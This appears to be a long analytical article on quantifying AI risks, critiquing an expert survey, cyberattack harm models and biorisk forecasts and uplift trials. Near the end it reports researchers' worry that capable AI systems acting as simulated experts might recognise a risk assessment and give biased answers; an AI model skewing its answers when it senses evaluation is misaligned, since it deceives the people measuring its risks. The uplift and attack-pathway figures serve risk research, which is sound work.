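Besides the index, the researchers have a dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, which sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe unless the user chooses the average. That seems the better default for anyone worried about very large losses, but it has the same flaw as the UK grid's open-ended top band, because it counts every catastrophe as equally bad. If a typical catastrophe from environmental harm cost $200 billion and a typical one from misalignment cost $5 trillion, the same 17% chance would give expected losses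 of $34 billion and $850 billion, and misalignment would move to the top of the table. The survey had no question about how large a catastrophe the experts had in mind.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

Axios' news report on the study, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), describes a catastrophic outcome as an event. The survey question doesn't mention an event, and some experts added up losses over the whole five years.

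One expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues took the catastrophic threshold for cyberattacks to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and thought attacks involving AI were already well past it. The same argument appears in a comment about AI financial scams. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic even if AI had made society much better off.

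Averaging these readings can produce a number that no expert believes. Suppose a fifth of a panel adds up annual losses and puts 80 points on catastrophic, while the rest picture a single disaster and put 5. The average is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20%, close to the figures at the top of the ranking. The averages don't show how often this happened, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. They set no test of consensus for the severity scores, so the figures average over that disagreement.

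The Delphi scale's thresholds also give financial losses much more weight relative to deaths than the UK's risk register does. The Delphi scale treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The register's top grade starts at about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, which implies at least £10 million per death. The Delphi weighting probably raises the scores of risks that are mainly economic.

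Saeri and colleagues had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing with six experts, because some risks were causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left no category for a loss of $50 billion, which is too large to count as severe but too small to count as catastrophic, and at least one expert asked where to put it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think that fixing the thresholds would take a separate Delphi study of the scale.

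Another expert asked whether to count all the harm AI is involved in or only the harm that would not have happened without it. The distinction matters a lot for risks like fraud, which was a large industry before AI. The survey didn't separate the two, so its probabilities can't be treated as estimates of how much AI adds to the risk.

### Risks that overlap

The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe are hard to tell apart. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while dangerous capabilities covers harm that could come equally from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could plausibly go in both. The top two risks may therefore include some of the same scenarios.

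Some of the other risks are causes of harm rather than kinds of harm. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because they thought its damage should be counted under the risks it leads to. Either approach is reasonable, but when a ranking mixes them, a risk's position depends partly on which approach its raters preferred.

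The overlaps also make it impossible to add the risks up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all routes to the same disaster, that chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the 18 separate figures, because catastrophes are probably correlated.

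### Who answered, and in what format

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to AI risk research. The team invited 826 experts from its database and through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. It also recruited through a public self-nomination form and its professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and may be especially worried about their own specialism.

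Exaggerated scores could change the ranking only if the exaggeration varied between risks, which it could, because a different group scored each one. Suppose two risks each have a true 10% chance of catastrophe. If specialists in the first double it and specialists in the second raise it by half, the survey will show 20% and 15%, a gap nearly as large as the one between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. The authors argue that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of panel, but it doesn't make the percentages more accurate.

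The format may push scores up too. An expert who had no idea and spread the 100 points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, about the same as the highest averages in the study. Few experts probably did exactly that, but many may have left a few points in every box. This would help explain why even exposure to toxic content still gets a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation. If a few points of every score come from the format, the differences between risks are more informative than the scores themselves.

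The drop in scores after mitigation might have a similar cause. One expert noticed that mitigations had cut the scores for overreliance on AI by about 5 points, and wondered how much of this came from a habit of adjusting estimates by round numbers such as 5 or 10.

### Comparison with forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide an outside check because they include people with a record of accurate predictions. The best known on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the tournament of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. They also cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, far below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

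Most of that gap could come from the definitions. The tournament's catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold. If the chance of a disaster fell in proportion to its size, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths would correspond to about a 0.03% chance of 800 million, which is within the tournament range. If it fell only with the square root of the size, the answer would be about 0.8%, more than twice the top of the range. The Delphi figure also includes financial and political catastrophes that kill nobody, so the comparison can't show which group is right. (Forecasters have since estimated the chances of narrower events, such as AI-enabled epidemics.)

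Still, Saeri and colleagues note that in long-range forecasting, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. This is a reason to suspect that the Delphi levels are too high, though the general forecasters could be wrong instead, since nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes.

The authors reply that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose test because a tenfold error could be larger than every difference in the ranking. The highest and lowest of the 24 probabilities differ by less than a factor of five.

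This weakens the study's boldest conclusion. In its public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks cited in the paper come from US dam safety, where engineers can inspect the structure and study past failures. In a footnote to the paper, Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and add that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. That seems right, and it makes the 10% line a poor way to decide which risks are intolerable. The case for concern doesn't depend on that line, though, because even a tenth of the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities would be a 2% chance of catastrophe within five years.

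### Results that hold on more than one measure

The survey also asked all 272 experts, whatever their specialism, to pick up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th for severity.

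Saeri and colleagues suggest that vivid risks outside people's own fields may have attracted votes, or that the severity scale misses things experts care about. Some comments support the second explanation. One expert chose overreliance because it develops slowly and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another chose loss of human agency partly because they expected people to neglect it. A five-year severity score leaves out both considerations, but they are good reasons to work on a problem now.

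Three risks rank high on every measure the team used: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. They are in the top five for both severity and concern, and they have the three highest chances of catastrophe among the published figures. Those chances stay above 10% even with mitigations. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five only for severity. The same experts supplied many of these answers, so the measures don't independently confirm each other. Their agreement does show that the three risks don't rank high just because of how the index is calculated, and it makes a reasonable case for examining them first.

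The study is much less useful for choosing within those categories. As with dangerous capabilities, a single score for "weapons and cyberattacks" covers very different threats. A government deciding whether to spend its next £10 million on hospital cybersecurity or on screening orders for synthetic DNA would find both problems covered by the same 21% figure. Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad because finer ones would have overburdened people answering three rounds of questions.

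## Estimating expected harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks

Some researchers break a hazard into quantities they can estimate separately, then calculate expected harm from those estimates. This gives more detail than a single score for "weapons and cyberattacks". Cyberattacks suit this approach because they are common enough that there is at least some data on how often criminals attack and how much the damage costs.

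### The pathway model

A pathway is one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, such as gangs that use ransomware to extort small businesses. Its expected harm over a year is the number of attempts (N), multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h):

E[H] = N × P × h

If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $200,000, the expected harm is 10,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $100 million a year.

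The harm that AI adds is the sum over all pathways with AI, minus the same sum without it:

Added harm = Σ(N × P × h, with AI) − Σ(N × P × h, without AI)

AI could raise any of the three factors, and the increases multiply. With 20% more attempts, a success rate of 6% instead of 5% and 10% more damage per success, expected harm in the example rises to 12,000 × 0.06 × $220,000 = $158.4 million, so AI adds $58.4 million.

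Most attacks have several stages, and an attack fails if any required stage fails. The overall success rate is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing a stage once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give an illustrative set of values for seven stages of an attack on a company:

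0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

Only about one attempt in twelve succeeds, even though the attacker has at least an even chance at every stage. Small improvements compound, so if AI raised each probability by a tenth of its value (from 50% to 55%, for example), the overall success rate would almost double, to 16%.

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on success at the earlier stages. For example, half the attempts at a three-stage attack might come from experts, who complete each stage 90% of the time, and half from beginners, who complete each stage 10% of the time. The average success rate at the first stage is 50%, and using that figure for all three stages gives 0.5³ = 12.5%. The true rate is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%, because anyone who gets past the first stage is probably an expert and will probably get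 past the others too.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025 the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), which sets out six steps for building such models: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose key risk indicators, estimate how AI changes each factor, and combine the estimates. A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity, such as a benchmark score, that modellers use to infer a risk model's inputs.

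In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. They favoured kinds of attack that had happened often, and left out unrealistic scenarios, near-duplicates, and scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine therefore aren't a fair sample of cyberattacks, and if most of them show uplift, that is partly because of how the team picked them.

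Each model has four factors, because the team split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. For the baseline, it used data from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI. In the scenario for ransomware against small businesses, ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4% of the attempts succeed. A success costs about $0.8 million on average, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery and $165,000 is ransom (averaged over all victims, most of whom don't pay). The baseline is therefore:

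10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team scaled the model up to all ransomware attackers and got about $600 million a year in ransoms, fairly close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, reported for 2024. This check covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the modelled harm, and doesn't test the recovery costs.

The team considered about two dozen benchmarks as key risk indicators and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team tied each factor to one benchmark and asked, for instance, how many gangs there would be if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one. At the time, leading AI systems solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench ones. Neither benchmark tests the ability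 to deceive people, which fraud depends on. Murray and colleagues also concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either score.

Getting human estimates was slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to join a two-round Delphi study of the small-business ransomware scenario. The team asked each expert for 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, each with a plausible range and a reason. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five cybersecurity experts. One human expert reviewed all its answers and flagged implausible ones.

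The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range that one expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times with different experts to produce a distribution of possible totals. In the small-business ransomware scenario, based on 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' ranges, estimated annual harm with the AI of late 2025 ran from $8.8 million (the 5th percentile) to $1.75 billion (the 95th), a roughly 200-fold difference.

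### What the nine models found

Expected harm with the AI of late 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from a higher success rate or greater damage in others. Expected harm was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task the team used.

Estimates of expected harm fell for espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other reason looks like a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the most likely value goes up.

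SaferAI calculated the mean of a quantity such as damage per attack as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline runs from $0.1 million to $10 million, with $1 million as the most likely value, which gives a mean of $2.35 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to $1.2 million, but gives a range of $0.5 million to $2 million, the mean is only $1.22 million. AI then appears to roughly halve the mean damage, although the expert thought it would increase the most likely damage.

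Human and simulated experts both estimated risk in the small-business ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities for completing each stage of the attack were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so halving the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack cuts the total to an eighth. The humans' estimate of the overall increase in risk could therefore be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

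Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may have systematically underestimated the total risk. The human experts' answers are also an unreliable standard for comparison. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

SaferAI's team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but thinks they can be useful for relative comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. The warning is clearly justified, but the claim about comparisons seems optimistic. The problem with narrow ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease in two scenarios, and such an error can also change a ranking.

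### The cost of releasing one model

In its models, SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. In practice, access depends on how the developer releases the AI, and Anterola and colleagues account for this in the calculation. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

The baseline is what cybercrime would cost the world without AI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates this at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. According to Anterola and colleagues, the estimate draws on a review of 27 earlier figures and combines a survey of UK businesses, a survey of individuals in the US, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. It includes the cost of defences but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. People reported $16.6 billion in losses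 to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the estimate, so a baseline that used only reported losses would probably be far too low.

A limit such as "no more than a 10% increase in cybercrime" has no clear meaning without a baseline. If cybercrime causes an estimated $500 billion in losses a year, a 10% increase is $50 billion a year, but the estimate is so uncertain that the increase could be anywhere from $10 billion to $100 billion.

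Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. For each one, they then estimate how many extra attempts there would be if Mythos Preview were open to the public through Anthropic's online interface, and how many of those attempts would succeed:

| Pathway | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
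|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Basic malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15bn |
| Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12bn |
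| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6bn |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $25bn | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35bn | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
| Disruption of infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18bn | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12bn | 2% | 0.1% | under $0.01bn |
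| Total | | | | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

In the first row, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. If 12% of them succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The 60% success rate for attacks on large firms comes from an AISI test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In the last four rows, the extra attempts succeed much less often than existing ones because the authors assume they come from less skilled people who mostly fail.

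Next come the release conditions. Each has a multiplier for how much of the added harm would occur, compared with public access. For open weights, where anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards, the multiplier is 2. For public access with safety filters it is between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the attacker. "Trusted access" means that only vetted customers can use the model. Its multiplier runs from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers more easily. Grouping the added harm by the attackers' skill, from lowest to highest, gives this total for trusted access:

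26.4 × 0.001 + 23.25 × 0.005 + 18 × 0.009 + 0.24 × 0.045 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ $0.32 billion

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a limit of $1 billion, a figure from California law. To stay below it, the developer's safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of the $67.9 billion in added harm under public access.

Every total rises or falls in proportion to the baseline, so the calculation is easy to repeat at both ends of the interval:

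| | Baseline $100bn | Baseline $500bn | Baseline $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Trusted access | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |
| Exposure allowed under a $1bn limit | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.74% |

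The permitted exposure varies tenfold, but public access is over the limit and trusted access is under it in every column.

### How much depends on the inputs

The $67.9 billion estimate for public access would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. However, that table varies only the baseline. Anterola and colleagues set most of the other inputs themselves and describe the figures as illustrations of the method. They also chose the values in the ten rows so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. As a result, the last two rows imply about seven attacks a year costing at least $3 billion each, even without AI, which seems far too many.

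The result for trusted access is much more fragile. The multipliers have no published source, and raising the one for attacks on large firms from 0.009 to 0.05 would increase the total from $0.32 billion to $1.05 billion. Anterola and colleagues say independent audits would be needed to show whether a real vetting scheme keeps out as many attackers as they assume.

The AISI test result, which is supposed to measure how dangerous the model is, has surprisingly little effect. A model that failed every attempt in the test would still add $49.9 billion under public access, and one that always succeeded would add about $80 billion. This is because 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from the first four rows, whose inputs have no direct connection to the test. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access even to a model that never completed the simulated attack, which makes it a poor way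 to tell models apart. (Anterola and colleagues propose a separate trigger for extra safeguards that uses the test result and doesn't depend on the dollar figures.)

An attack that succeeds in a simulated network may also fail against a real company. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying values for seven stages, which gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the test, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. Most of the stage values come from SaferAI's small-business ransomware scenario, although the simulated attack has a different goal. The calculation also treats the stages as independent across pathways and doesn't adjust for the attacker's skill, so it could contain the same kind of error that turned 36.5% into 12.5% in the earlier example.

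Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the overall total only to about $52 billion. But it would cut the added harm from ransomware against large firms from $12 billion to $1.7 billion, which matters a lot to anyone using the table to decide which attacks to defend against first. Adding up the rows can also count some harm twice, because the pathways can overlap. For example, a password stolen in one attack may enable a later ransomware attack.

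The total is too low for two reasons. First, the table counts only extra attempts, whereas the general formula also includes any improvement in the attacks criminals would have made anyway. If existing attackers in the first six rows reached the same success rates as the new ones, the total would rise by $96.5 billion. Second, Anterola and colleagues assume that extra attempts are a modest percentage of existing ones. AI systems that ran attacks by themselves could make far more attempts, because the number would no longer depend on how many criminals there are.

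The biggest omission in the other direction is AI's benefit to defence, which the main calculation sets to zero even though AI can help companies find flaws and block attacks. In a test that cut the added harm in the first four rows by 75%, the total fell to $30.7 billion. Removing that harm completely would still leave about $18 billion. But defenders could also use AI against ordinary cybercrime, and a 14% cut to that $500 billion baseline would cancel the whole $67.9 billion. The calculation therefore estimates how much AI helps attackers, and can't show whether cybercrime would rise or fall overall.

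### An annual total and a single disaster

The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to address catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. The first row alone includes 1.9 million additional successful attacks costing $10,000 each.

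Only the last two rows have an average harm above $1 billion, and by their numbers AI would add one such attack about every 380 years. Attacks through suppliers average $500 million, and AI would add one of those about every three years, so some of them might exceed the legal limit too. The chance of a billion-dollar incident is a very different quantity from an annual total 68 times the limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally against settling too early on simplified risk scores, since one risk can cover many related scenarios.

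Estimating the chance of a very large attack requires a different kind of model. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It splits the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. Its evidence comes from past cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters. Treating willingness separately makes sense because many people who could launch such an attack may have no reason to.

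Past cases are less useful for estimating harm from attacks on the power grid. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the US grid. Such an attack would cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, making it about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

### Checking a risk model

Because these inputs are all weak, publishing a dollar figure may do more harm than good. Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree and then improve the estimates, which is much harder with words like "high risk".

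Numerical estimates can reveal disagreements that might go unnoticed if two teams both wrote "high risk". Before counting any effect of AI, Anterola and colleagues estimate that ransomware against small firms causes $55 billion in damage a year, while SaferAI estimates $102 million. Much of the gap arises because SaferAI models only ten gangs, which contain about a thirtieth of the people it thinks carry out ransomware attacks. Multiplying its figure by 30 gives about $3 billion, which is still only about an eighteenth of the other estimate. The rest of the gap arises because Anterola and colleagues assume about eight times as many attempts and three times the success rate, but about a third less damage per success. Better data on the number of attempts could settle a large part of the remaining disagreement.

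Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing like it happens, its makers know to revise it. That is true for a tenfold rise, but smaller effects are hard to detect. The $67.9 billion is 14% of a baseline that could be five times too high, and cybercrime could easily change by 14% in a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

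*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unsolved problems. Validating the models is one of the hardest, because the catastrophes they cover haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, incident records often don't show whether the attacker used AI. A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to measure, because fewer and fewer attacks are carried out without it.

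Another problem is that most current models assume their factors are independent, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Accounting for correlations would mean estimating one for each pair of factors, and a model with five factors has ten pairs, while one with ten factors has 45. Estimating all 45 would require a lot of work from experts, who are already scarce, and guessing them could add more uncertainty than it removes. For this reason, some workshop participants doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate.

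Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Modellers could include this adaptation, but that would require still more estimates. The alternative is to update the models often, but workshop participants worried that the field lacks the resources to do so.

SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out many other kinds of attack, so their total is better understood as a lower bound on the risk. A government can still use it to compare two defences, but not to establish that an AI model is safe to release, because much of the risk might come from the missing scenarios.

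Simulated experts would make it much cheaper to cover more scenarios, but an AI model would then be estimating the danger from AI models. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and give biased answers. They don't think this rules out simulated experts, but they want much more testing against human judgement and real data.

Modellers have no real outcomes to check their estimates against, but they can vary the inputs and see which ones change the result. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but both show that one defence would prevent more of it than another, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know. Such agreement is much weaker evidence if the models share inputs, as SaferAI's and Anterola's partly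 do.

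## Estimating expected harm where there are almost no past events

The cyber models are at least based on real crimes. Anterola and colleagues describe the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks with biological weapons as effectively zero, so none of the factors in the pathway formula comes from observation. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack each year or how often they would succeed, and any death toll is hypothetical.

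A long period without an event also rules out few estimates of its annual probability. Suppose fifty years pass without a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The probability of this is 86% (0.997⁵⁰) if the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.3%, and 47% if the annual chance is five times higher, at 1.5%. The fifty years are therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one.

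### Multiplying stages nobody has observed

Anterola and colleagues split a biological attack into six stages and multiply conditional probabilities across them, as in their cyber model. At some stages the main obstacle is a lack of information, which AI already does a lot to reduce. Other stages depend on physical access or on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually pick up by doing the work. Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains at the informational stages may not change the real risk much while the hands-on stages stay hard.

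A difficult hands-on stage limits how far AI can raise the chance of success, but the increase can still be large. In an invented chain with two informational stages at 50% each and one hands-on stage at 2%, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5%. If AI made both informational stages certain, the total would rise to 2%, the limit set by the hands-on stage. This would quadruple both the chance of success and the expected harm. Had the informational stages started at 90%, the same change would have raised the total by only 23%. The increase therefore depends on how much room for improvement the informational stages had before AI.

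The product can also be too low if the model leaves out alternative routes. If an attacker could complete a stage in any of three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing the stage would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A model that included only one of those routes would understate the risk almost threefold. Anterola and colleagues allow for alternative routes at two of their six stages, though they say experts still disagree about whether those routes are real.

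### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to skip the stages and ask people for the probability of the whole event. The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published in July 2025. It covered 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, first unconditionally and then under various assumptions about AI. These are the median expert's answers:

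| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers protect their most advanced models by keeping the weights private and guarding against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Several developers publish their weights, though, so the 0.4% applies to a possible policy, not present conditions.

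Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, within months of their answers, OpenAI's o3 model had reached one of them by matching the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably reached a second.

The experts' estimate may not have risen to 1.5% after o3's result. Someone who expects a capability in 2035, and has to imagine it arriving in early 2026, may picture AI that is far ahead in every respect, whereas o3 was far ahead on one test. There is some evidence that forecasters hadn't raised their estimates that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters after o3's result, using a slightly broader event that also counted $1 trillion in damage. Their median was still 0.3%.

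What happens in 2028 won't show which estimate is right, because a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% likely under one and 98.5% likely under the other.

### The novice trial

Experiments can test at least one input to these estimates, how much AI helps an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had internet access and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 had only the internet. They worked by themselves in a stocked laboratory for eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus.

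Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people succeeded than expected. At the actual success rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

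The result does show that access to mid-2025 models did not make even a quarter of novices competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish. If that had been the true rate, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

But a rise from 5% to 10% would have been easy to miss, even though it would double the success rate at this step in the chain and so double expected harm. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise.

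Other measures from the trial point to a modest benefit. Participants with AI got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the lack of a significant difference in the main result clearly doesn't show that AI made no difference.

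The study's conditions could bias the answer in either direction. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the separate skills into one project, but might also have longer than eight weeks and get better at using the AI (40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine). Novices are also only one group of concern. In September 2026 Anthropic described five worrying cases of biology research with its Claude models, and the users were scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026).

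Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double the forecast risk, presumably because forecasters think that few people want to start an epidemic and that other obstacles would remain.

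### Evidence since the trial

Tests of written work find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. This study also used mid-2025 models. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one difficult laboratory procedure.

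One explanation for the gap is that written help can't replace practical skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the novice trial, and their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined one core task that begins with a planning step requiring no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing that step, of whom only 12 finished the task, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But the participants' notebooks showed that just 29 of the 56 had a plan that could have worked, so the hands-on success rate could be as high as 41%.

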